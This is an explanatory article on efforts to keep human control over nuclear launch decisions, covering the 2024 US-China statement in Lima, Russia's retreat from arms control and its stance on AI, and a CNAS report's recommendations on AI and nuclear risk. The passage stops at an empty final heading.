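# Nicholas Lokker's work on keeping human control over nuclear launch decisions

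## How human control became a shared US-Chinese position by November 2024

Human control over nuclear weapons is the principle that a person, not an artificial intelligence system, decides whether to use them. Nicholas Lokker, a specialist on Russia and European security, has written on the prospects for that principle. In early 2025 he was a research associate in the Transatlantic Security Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and The Loop, a political science site, still listed him under that title in June 2025. His CNAS biography lists degrees in political science, Romance languages and European studies, and earlier jobs, including one at the European Parliament's research service.

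*Averting AI Armageddon*, a CNAS report published in February 2025 by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Lokker, examines where military AI affects nuclear weapons and nuclear risk. In a January 2025 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, Lokker argued that Russia was leaving arms control agreements because it saw them as part of a Western-dominated order it wanted to overturn.

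Both texts came out shortly after November 16, 2024, when China's president, Xi Jinping, joined President Joe Biden in Lima in affirming human control over nuclear launch decisions. China was the principle's most important new supporter. The United States had sought its agreement for about two years, and the wording became narrower during that time.

### What the president decides, and what machines may do

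Officials use the term nuclear "employment" to distinguish the decision to use nuclear weapons from decisions to build, deploy or maintain them. In the United States, the president makes that decision. The systems that support it are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Satellites and radars detect a possible missile launch, and analysts and software try to determine whether the signal is real and where the missile is heading. The president and advisers then discuss the evidence and the options, including waiting, over secure lines. If the president orders a strike, NC3 must let the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos verify that the order is genuine. It must also keep leaders in contact with those forces afterwards, in case the leaders want to recall them.

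AI can help at almost any point in this sequence without making decisions. Pranay Vaddi, former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, gave examples in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview. A model might detect an incoming attack sooner, giving the president more time to think. It might also merge intelligence reports faster than staff can, track which targets other strikes have already destroyed, or recommend options. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and later at the White House, said in the same interview that people who reduce the principle to "no AI in NC3" have it "profoundly wrong," because AI could greatly improve early warning. He wants to keep AI from giving the launch order itself.

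McGuire argues for keeping human control because automating the launch order would gain almost nothing and add a large risk. The president would have only a few very stressful minutes to decide, but the American system has backups even for an attack that kills the leadership. Vaddi argues that the decision to use nuclear weapons depends on politics, including whether the enemy's people would fight on, and does not think an analysis of targets destroyed can settle that. Their host, Jordan Schneider, replied that he already trusts driverless taxis more than an average human driver. He suggested that in 5 or 10 years, AI will do intelligence and targeting work better than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old." Vaddi thought that was probably right about the analysis, but still wanted the president to make the decision.

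If he is right on both counts, the president's decision will depend increasingly on work done by machines. A president who has only a few minutes to decide, and who is given a warning that software has judged genuine and a list of options that software has ranked, may do little more than accept them. An essay in War on the Rocks makes the general point that processing too fast for people to supervise, and errors that spread unnoticed through complex systems, can cause escalation even with a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot complete a given action until a person approves it.

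A similar problem arises after the order. Vaddi imagined a president approving one strike plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would strike their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works that way now. But a promise of human control over "the decision" would allow it, though a promise that also covered everything leading up to and following the decision might not. McGuire draws a firm line only at the initial decision and expects commanders, and probably AI, to make many of the decisions after a nuclear war has begun.

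### From an American rule to an appeal to Beijing

The idea came into American policy from people working on AI. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire had worked for the commission, and in mid-2021, by then at the White House, he proposed that the government officially adopt the position. He told ChinaTalk that the proposal puzzled Defense Department officials, but they let it through, he thinks, largely because they had more important disputes to deal with. The position became one sentence in a paragraph on unintended escalation in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy.

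Britain and France made the commitment with the United States the same year, for a conference to review the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated July 29, the three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons. The promise is seventh in a list of nine measures to reduce nuclear risk, and the paper does not use the term AI.

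Its scope is still wide. "Informing" covers warning and intelligence, and "executing" covers what happens after the order. The weak word is "critical," which the three governments did not define, so each can judge for itself which actions need a person. They offered the list for the whole conference to endorse, but they also used the paper to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine and its nuclear rhetoric, which must have made it harder for Moscow to support.

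The best-known appeal to China and Russia came almost by accident. On May 2, 2024, a journalist in Asia asked Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, whether the speed of cyberattacks would lead Washington to seek separate rules on human decision-making in its talks with China. Dean was not sure the question was about nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), but he answered as if it were. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said. He added that the United States had made that commitment publicly with Britain and France and would welcome a similar statement by China and Russia. In *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, Torode (2024) reported the remark worldwide for Reuters as a call on both governments.

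China had already come close to this position in March 2024, when its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called on countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control at all times. Jeremy Chan, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, cited the speech in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* as a sign that Beijing agreed with Washington on the substance. Chan nevertheless thought that China might hold back from an explicit statement because the United States would neither rule out using nuclear weapons first nor reduce its stockpile. If so, China's silence was a bargaining position and not evidence that it planned to automate launches.

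For some months Chan's caution looked right. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), but no joint position on nuclear use followed. In July another State Department official, Alexandra Bell, told a meeting of NPT members that the United States had encouraged China and Russia to draw the same "clear red line." In her *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2024), Bell also discussed a package that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had proposed to all five nuclear-weapon states in 2023, including a human in the loop for nuclear command and control, crisis communication channels and advance notice of missile launches. The five had not reached consensus on it.

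The United States meanwhile tightened its own rule. On October 24, 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a broad plan for how defense and intelligence agencies use AI. The nuclear provision is in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The last item in its list of forbidden uses bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision "to initiate or terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

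Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, pointed out that agencies could seek a waiver from the framework's safeguards on high-impact uses of AI but not from its prohibitions. That made the nuclear rule about as firm as an internal policy can be, but a committee of senior officials could still amend the policy, and its drafters added a footnote saying that it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

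### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met just over three weeks later, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Peru. It was their last meeting before Biden left office. The White House (2024) published a readout, or official summary, with a paragraph on AI. After general language about AI risks and international cooperation, the key sentence states that the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ..." On military AI more broadly, they stressed the need to weigh the risks carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner."

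The Chinese side also published this point. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a Xinhua dispatch on the Chinese government's website, reports that the two presidents stressed the need for human control, "instead of AI," over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American sentence leaves the contrast with AI implicit. Vaddi, who was on the National Security Council staff under Biden, remembers the sentence as identical in the two governments' readouts. He told ChinaTalk that in arms control diplomacy with China, "you can call it a win" when both sides print the same sentence.

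Sullivan explained the statement's importance to reporters in Lima, in a briefing that the White House later published. The two countries had never made this statement before. He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but worried that in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He thought a simple proposition was a good place to start. He also classed the statement as risk reduction, which aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

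One reporter asked what had changed, since China had refused earlier that year to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, and said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House readout contains no American concession on first use or stockpile size, so the obstacles Chan had identified apparently did not stop China from endorsing one short sentence. China may have found that sentence easier to accept because it required less than the Western texts did.

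The 2022 paper and the October framework both cover actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Vaddi called the statement "much simpler" and less expansive than the earlier commitments. A government could let AI assess the warning, draw up the options and direct the weapons after the order, and still comply with the statement as long as a person gave the order. This makes the statement much less reassuring to the other side in a crisis, because a false warning or a skewed list of options would do its damage before anyone made the decision.

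Sullivan spoke of an agreement, but Vaddi said he would not use that word, and his description fits the documents better. The two leaders signed nothing in Lima. Each government issued its own summary saying that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not involved. Neither summary defined "human control" or "decision." Nearly a year later, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) that there was still little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop."

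Biden and Xi also did not provide a way to check compliance. That would have been hard in any case, since governments guard the details of how their militaries use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over one another's nuclear weapons. The readout calls for continued use of existing diplomatic and military channels, but it does not set up a working group on AI and nuclear weapons or give a date for further talks on them.

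Sullivan did not promise further steps. He said that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards them, but that whether China would do so was up to China. The same was true of the United States, where Donald Trump was to take office in January. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the new administration would carry out what Biden and Xi had agreed on AI, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

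## Lokker on Russia's retreat from arms control, and whether it would accept the norm

Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, took no part in the Lima statement. Two months later, on January 13, 2025, Lokker published a commentary, *In Russia's perceived war with the West, arms control is collateral damage*, explaining why Moscow was abandoning its existing nuclear agreements. He wrote it alone, and it does not discuss AI, but it is relevant to whether human control could become a norm (a shared expectation about how states behave) that includes Russia.

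### What Russia dropped and what it kept

Lokker's main example is New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which the two countries agreed in early 2021 to extend. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that summer refused on-site inspections under the treaty. In November it pulled out of a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled problems in carrying out the treaty. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START. In November 2023 it formally withdrew from the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which had capped tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear forces. A few months later it rejected an American offer of unconditional talks on a successor to New START.

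Lokker sees these steps as part of a broader pattern of nuclear threats. In November 2024, after the White House let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia, the Kremlin rewrote its doctrine to lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. The doctrine now allows their use in response to a threat to Russia's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and Russia decides what counts as such a threat.

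He also reports evidence that Russia had not fully retreated from arms control. The latest annual American assessment had found that Russia was probably still within New START's numerical limits, though the lack of inspections made this harder to confirm. Russia still notified Washington of strategic exercises and ballistic missile launches, and did so even before it fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in late November 2024. It still wanted to limit American intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Putin had proposed this in 2019, but only after Russia deployed a missile of that kind in violation of an earlier treaty.

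Russia seems to have kept the measures that serve its own interests. The numerical limits spare it an expensive arms race. In February 2024, Putin warned that the West wanted to exhaust Russia as it had exhausted the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Launch notifications make it less likely that Washington will mistake a test for an attack. Russia first gave up the part of New START that let Americans inspect its forces.

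### Two explanations for the retreat

According to Lokker, the "fundamental driver" is that Russia has made arms control part of its larger conflict with the Western-dominated order. He cites Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov, who justified refusing the American offer by saying that Washington had abandoned the principles on which the two countries once cooperated. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov had been more explicit in January 2023, saying that Russia would return to compliance with New START if the United States accepted the security guarantees that Moscow had demanded in late 2021.

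Lokker's second explanation is coercion. The Kremlin assumes, "not without reason" in his view, that Western governments tolerate less risk than it does. By tying arms control to Ukraine, it tells them that the breakdown of talks is a result of their support for Kyiv.

Russia would behave similarly under either explanation, and some of the evidence, such as Ryabkov's condition, fits both. If Russia is bargaining, it may settle once it gets enough of what it wants in Ukraine, but it may not settle if it objects to the existing order itself.

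Russian diplomats give a different history. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Belousov (2026) told the NPT review conference on April 29 that the United States had rejected a Russian offer to preserve New START's legacy through voluntary limits. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter analysis of Russia's report to the conference, calls that offer empty because Russia had refused for years to carry out the treaty's verification measures or discuss a successor.

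Moscow has a stronger point about the longer record. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' list of treaties lost before the 2022 invasion includes those on missile defense (2002), intermediate-range missiles (2019) and observation flights (2021). The United States was the first to leave all three, though it accused Russia of violating the last two. Lokker's argument therefore explains Russia's tactics since 2022 better than it explains the whole collapse of arms control.

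Later events have supported Lokker's account of those tactics. In a second speech with the same title, on May 5, 2026, Belousov (2026) said that disarmament "cannot be considered separately from the general political-military and strategic context." He applied the same reasoning to nuclear risk reduction, saying that no model for it could work until the nuclear powers dealt with the root causes of their disputes.

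Lokker advised NATO governments to prepare for a long period without arms control. In the meantime, they could pursue more modest measures to reduce risk, including verification that does not need Moscow's active cooperation. He also warned against accepting any terms to get an agreement, and thought Donald Trump might be tempted to do so, given his apparent sympathy for some Russian demands on European security.

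### What the argument implies for a human-control pledge

A pledge that people will decide on nuclear use requires much less of Russia than New START did. It doesn't limit weapons or allow inspections, and it costs almost nothing. Russia could withhold the pledge as leverage, but Western governments are unlikely to reduce their support for Ukraine in exchange for a one-sentence pledge about AI.

Lokker's first explanation points to a bigger obstacle. The United States, Britain and France wrote the 2022 promise, and a government that sees arms control as a Western project has little reason to endorse it. Such a government could make a similar promise in its own words, or jointly with China, without conceding anything to the West.

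Lokker named three developments that might bring Russia back to arms control. Economic strain could make Russia want limits, because it could not afford a larger arsenal. Its partners, above all China but also India, could press it to engage. In the longer term, a successor to Putin could use arms control to repair Russia's image.

The first would do little for a human-control pledge, which saves no money. A successor might well see the pledge as an easy gesture, but nobody can plan on that. Pressure from partners looks more promising than it did when Lokker wrote. China had already endorsed human control in Lima. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control," according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Both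 partners Lokker named could now ask Russia to match their own statements.

In their joint report, Lokker and three colleagues are more cautious about China's role. In the summary, which CNAS published a month after Lokker's commentary, they predict that dealing with either Russia or China on AI and nuclear weapons will be difficult, partly because the two countries are coordinating more closely. Lokker treats the same relationship in his commentary as a possible source of pressure on Russia. The two views are compatible, since China's influence over Russia helps only if Beijing chooses to use it on this issue.

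### What Russia has said about AI and nuclear use

For most of 2025, Russia accepted human control in general but resisted any outside definition of it. In a comment on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. The Arms Control Association reports that in the same comment Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

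Vorontsov (2025) repeated this position at the UN General Assembly on October 27 in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He added that each state should choose its own form of control and that "direct control should not be the only option." He also said that any rules should consider the limits set by the person who plans an operation and creates the scenarios for using a weapon. On that view, someone who sets the conditions in advance might count as in control, even if nobody approves the final action. Vorontsov was speaking about AI weapons in general and did not mention nuclear ones.

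Three days later Russia addressed nuclear weapons directly, opposing a resolution Mexico had proposed on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to the transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and said that any commitments made before they did would be speculative. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion as part of broader talks on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or race to build more weapons.

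The complaint about definitions has some merit. SIPRI also found that the lack of a shared understanding was hindering new norms. The committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and both Russia and the United States voted against it, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A vote against the resolution therefore did not prove that a government rejected human control.

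About six months later, Russia made its own declaration in its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference. The report states that the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. It adds that Russia "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons," under strict control by its highest military and political leaders, and calls this approach "an absolute constant" in the face of technological progress. Strategic Simplicity quotes the passage in translation and describes it as encouraging, with no known Russian precedent.

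States had not agreed on any definitions in the meantime, so Russia probably objected in October less to the principle than to letting others decide what it means. The new wording suits that position because other governments would have trouble showing that Russia had broken it. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broader than the decision covered in Lima, but "decisive involvement" is vaguer than "control", and the passage describes what Russia says it already does.

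### Perimeter and the missing president

Russia also has a particular reason to keep the wording loose. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand," to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe it as semi-autonomous. By their account, if the system detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and could not reach the high leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official who operated the system, leaving a person to launch the weapons.

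New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes the system differently, as "apparently designed" to launch the whole remaining arsenal itself once sensors had confirmed nuclear strikes and it had lost contact with the General Staff. The essay says that Russia still keeps Perimeter in service, with the caveat "as far as I know." *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay reposted by Reader Supported News, adds that the system started its checks only after someone had activated it during a nuclear crisis.

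People may therefore have had two roles in Perimeter, turning it on and making the final launch. The accounts disagree about the second role, which is the one that matters most for a pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz's version is more specific and less hedged, but it describes the Soviet system and does not settle how Russia would operate Perimeter today.

If an officer launches the missiles, Perimeter has a human in the loop and arguably satisfies the Lima wording. It fits less easily with Russia's statement that the president makes the decision, because the system is meant for when the president cannot. Moscow could reply, in line with Vorontsov's remarks about planners, that the president decides in advance by having the system activated. But machines would still determine whether an attack had happened and whether the leadership was gone, and an officer who could reach nobody would have little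 basis for doubting them. If the system launches by itself, a pledge of human control would be false unless turning the system on counted as the decision.

Russia could clear this up only by revealing how its forces would retaliate after losing their leaders, which any nuclear power would be very reluctant to do. It may also benefit from the uncertainty. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined crisis in 2030, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others that an automated system would launch if sensors detected NATO intervening. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and the members of parliament 9 points more likely to support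 backing down.

The effects are modest. The parliamentarians did not find the automated threat more believable on average, and the researchers told respondents that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove it. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. Still, the experiment shows one way a pledge could put Russia at a disadvantage. A threat of automatic launch works only if the other side believes it, and a public promise of human control makes it harder to believe. For a government that uses nuclear fear as Lokker describes, that is a better reason to withhold the pledge than its value as a bargaining chip.

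### How far Russia might go

Russia made its own declaration in 2026, going further than Lokker's commentary might suggest it would. A joint declaration with the United States is harder but plausible. In January 2022, weeks before invading Ukraine, Russia joined the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states in a statement on preventing nuclear war, which Belousov says Moscow initiated. In November 2026 it joined the United States and China in the Shenzhen declaration. That declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the text reproduced in People's Daily's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI. Lokker's linkage argument evidently does not rule out short, non-binding statements.

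Russia's acceptance of the norm may depend as much on the forum as on the wording. Strategic Simplicity interprets Russia's NPT report as a refusal to work on risk reduction through the group of five nuclear-weapon states, where American officials had hoped to secure a human-control pledge. The same report lists measures that Russia will continue by itself or under existing agreements, including launch notifications and communication lines. A pledge that copied the Lima wording and was agreed with Washington and Beijing would fit that approach better than the 2022 Western text, whose promise about "informing and executing" a decision would raise questions about Perimeter.

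Schwartz and Horowitz want to go beyond a declaration to a legally binding ban on automated nuclear launch, which each country would also write into its domestic law. They concede that the ban might be impossible to verify, but argue that countries would face worse consequences for violating a formal commitment. Russia has given little sign that it would accept such a ban. Vorontsov told the General Assembly that there were "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on AI weapons, and a binding text would need definitions, which Russia has refused to accept from others.

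## The February 2025 report on AI and nuclear weapons, and the steps it proposed

Western governments had not settled on definitions either, and their 2022 promise did not define "critical." In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon*, Lokker and his three co-authors ask US policymakers to write criteria for "exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop." This is one of eight recommendations, and it comes from a framework that treats human control as only one of the factors that determine the risk.

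### Where human control fits in the framework

The authors wrote for foreign policy generalists. They start from China's nuclear buildup, which has turned a contest between the United States and Russia into a more volatile three-sided one just as military AI has advanced. They call the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons the AI-nuclear nexus and divide it into three areas: nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), the nuclear balance, and entanglement.

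A human-control pledge applies most directly to NC3. The nuclear balance concerns the forces themselves, including whether they could survive an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) gives an example of how AI might affect that balance. If one country could use AI to reliably find another's submerged missile submarines, the second would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the temptation to strike first would grow.

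Entanglement is a link between conventional and nuclear systems that lets a conventional attack or error raise nuclear risk. If one satellite carries both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders, an attack on it during a conventional war may look like the start of a nuclear one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, China, Russia and the United States are installing AI decision aids in both their conventional and nuclear command systems.

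In the CNAS framework, the risk created by a particular use of AI depends on the role of humans, whether the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI gives the advantage to attackers or defenders. A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down the whole system because nothing else can replace or correct it.

Human control, which falls under the role of humans, can do a lot in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) but very little elsewhere. For example, a promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not restrict a machine that tracks submarines, even if the tracking frightens the other side into deciding sooner.

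### The 1983 false alarm, with AI added

A Soviet false alarm can illustrate how the three factors interact, though this application of them is not CNAS's. On September 26, 1983, a satellite warning system showed what looked like five American intercontinental missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department institute, the system gave the alert its highest confidence level and Petrov had a duty to report it. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

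In the blog essay *The Petrov guardrail*, Ramirez attributes Petrov's decision not to report an attack to "a gut-level resistance to the data." Petrov later gave a more specific reason, that a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Ramirez also writes that reporting an attack would almost certainly have set off full retaliation. Nobody can know that, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a launch.

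An AI model might have classified the flashes better than the Soviet software did. If it had been trained on years of satellite images, it might have recognized sunlight on clouds, and Petrov would never have seen an alarm. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning is already semi-automated.

If the model had made the same mistake, the outcome would have depended on what other evidence the officer had. Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites. An officer who sees only the model's verdict, perhaps with a plausible explanation of why Washington might begin with five missiles, would also count as a human in the loop but would have much less evidence for judging whether the alarm was real. Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms, so the officer needs evidence that does not come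 from the classifier.

Whether the model is a single point of failure depends on the other sensors. A ground radar can expose a satellite's mistake if separate software and people interpret the radar data. If one model merges the two feeds, a single error can make both sensors seem to agree.

Nobody was trying to deceive Petrov, but in a future crisis an attacker might use AI to plant false data in a warning network, and the defender might use AI to detect the intrusion. The balance between attacker and defender matters more when time is short. The Irregular Warfare Center judges that Russia's hypersonic and counterspace weapons have left less time to verify an alert than at any point since the Cold War.

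### The eight recommendations

Washington could carry out four of the report's eight recommendations by itself. The others need allies or rivals.

| Recommendation | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|
| Build knowledge of the AI-nuclear nexus and of how the three powers approach it | The United States alone |
| Write policy and technical criteria for how and when humans stay in the loop | The United States alone |
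| Include AI in oversight and reviews of the US nuclear arsenal | The United States alone |
| Invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities, to make attacks there less attractive and limit entanglement | The United States alone |
| Consult allies on how AI affects extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them | The United States and its allies |
| Pursue risk reduction and crisis management with China and Russia | Bilateral, with each rival |
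| Bring AI into nuclear diplomacy, and nuclear risk into AI diplomacy | Bilateral or multilateral |
| Establish and promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear and other strategic weapons | Multilateral in the end, though one or two governments can start |

The recommendation on norms covers other strategic capabilities as well as the launch order. Human control over nuclear launch was the obvious place to begin, because many governments already accepted it. In June 2025 SIPRI (2025) found that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to keep human control over nuclear use.

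Larger groups have had trouble agreeing on even that much. Shanahan notes that the original draft of the State Department's political declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear employment decisions, while the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. At a June 2024 meeting summarized in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable*, experts observed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had not agreed on a general declaration of human responsibility for nuclear decisions. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). Five months after the experts met, the United States and China agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

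That history is a reason to start with two governments. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that the United States and China build on the Lima statement by first reaching a preliminary agreement on safety goals, then using the meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and the NPT review process to bring in other countries. Russia would join at the second stage, when it could block a common text but could not undo the agreement between the United States and China.

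The CNAS report also proposes discussing AI in nuclear talks and nuclear risk in AI talks. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a reason to think this could work. Concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation while traditional arms control has little, so agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject. The paper presents this as a possibility for a new project to explore and describes progress so far as modest. Combining the two subjects also has a drawback, because a government that already ties arms control to Ukraine, as Lokker says Russia does, would be able to withhold cooperation on AI too.

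CNAS recommends a "comprehensive set" of risk-reduction measures with China and Russia, while acknowledging the obstacles. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests what such measures might look like. Governments would test their hotlines regularly, add AI incidents and cyber disruption to their crisis procedures, and review the notice they give of exercises involving autonomous systems or systems with both conventional and nuclear roles.

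A hotline would have been of limited use in 1983, because a Soviet leader who called Washington would have heard a denial whether or not missiles were coming. Advance notice of launches does more against false alarms, but it would not have helped in 1983, when the alarm came from sunlight on clouds.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Saltini and Pan write that a promise to keep humans in the loop may be "little more than an illusion of safety," because the person who decides may still depend on flawed information from AI. Operators may also trust a system too much to examine its output, or distrust it so much that they hesitate when speed matters. Either can distort a decision even when the system works as intended.

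Shanahan extends the objection beyond NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on troop movements, another office might build the summary into a regional assessment, and planners might then base a strike option on that assessment. The president might not know that a model had been involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

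Both works describe the AI of 2024 and 2025 as too unreliable and opaque for such tasks. Models have improved quickly since then, and fewer errors would help. But people tend to trust machines too much, especially under stress. Better models could worsen this automation bias, since operators who have never seen a system fail have little reason to check it.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay in AI Frontiers, disputes how close the danger is. It argues that militaries are spending billions of dollars on AI but not on putting it into nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give up such decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch.

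This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will launch nuclear weapons by itself, but it does not address Shanahan's concern. He agreed in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he is worried about the systems around it. For example, Xi can keep sole authority over a launch and still read briefings that a model helped to write.

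The CNAS recommendation on criteria partly answers the objection. It applies to "all nuclear-related processes," while the Lima statement covers a single decision, and it treats how and when a person takes part as questions to settle. The framework also covers single points of failure, which helps because a person's approval is worth more when independent systems supply the evidence.

The criteria still need to be written, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand AI's role in NC3. The unsettled terms that SIPRI lists also include "human-on-the-loop," which usually means that a person watches a system and can stop it, but the system does not wait for approval. Whether that counts as human control matters especially when the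 person has only three minutes to step in.

Lin (2025) prefers "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" because these phrases focus attention on what the person should be doing. That is a better focus, but the phrases leave "meaningful" and "appropriate" as vague as the Western governments left "critical." Russia has already objected to "meaningful human control" for that reason.

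Useful criteria would have to be much more concrete. For a warning center like Petrov's, they might change what the human in the loop can do by requiring that the duty officer have access to the raw sensor data, that a second sensor not rely on the same model, and that crews regularly practice with convincing false alarms.

### Putting a number on the risk

Saltini and Pan would judge the whole nuclear command system by its results. They borrow the approach from American regulation of nuclear power, which by 1986 had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. They suggest, as an example, keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. To estimate that risk, analysts would draw an event tree, starting with a fault, such as an AI system generating false threat data, and multiplying its frequency by the chance that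 each successive safeguard fails to stop it.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an AI system produces false threat data once a year. Backup systems miss 1 in 1,000 of these errors, operators miss 1 in 100 of the errors that get past the backups, and leaders act on 1 in 100 of those that remain:

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per year

That is right at the limit, and the risk can be higher with a human still in the loop. If the operators come to trust the system and miss 1 error in 10, the risk rises to 1 in a million, ten times the limit. If their displays run on the same model as the backups, they may miss every error that the backups miss, which makes the risk 1 in 100,000.

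Real figures would be very hard to obtain. Some 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch rule out only a yearly risk above about 4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the risk is as low as 1 in 10 million would require tests and models of how each safeguard fails. Saltini and Pan concede that the technique has trouble with human and organizational behavior, which is what the dispute over human control is about.

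Saltini and Pan argue that even a failed attempt to calculate the risk would be worthwhile, because it would show how inadequate a commitment to human control is on its own. This is only partly convincing. A government that failed would learn that it did not know how safe its system was, but it would also lose the main alternative to fixed rules. Saltini and Pan note that nuclear power regulators kept some fixed rules and redundant safeguards for cases that calculation handles badly. Requiring a human decision could be one such safeguard.

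### What another government could check

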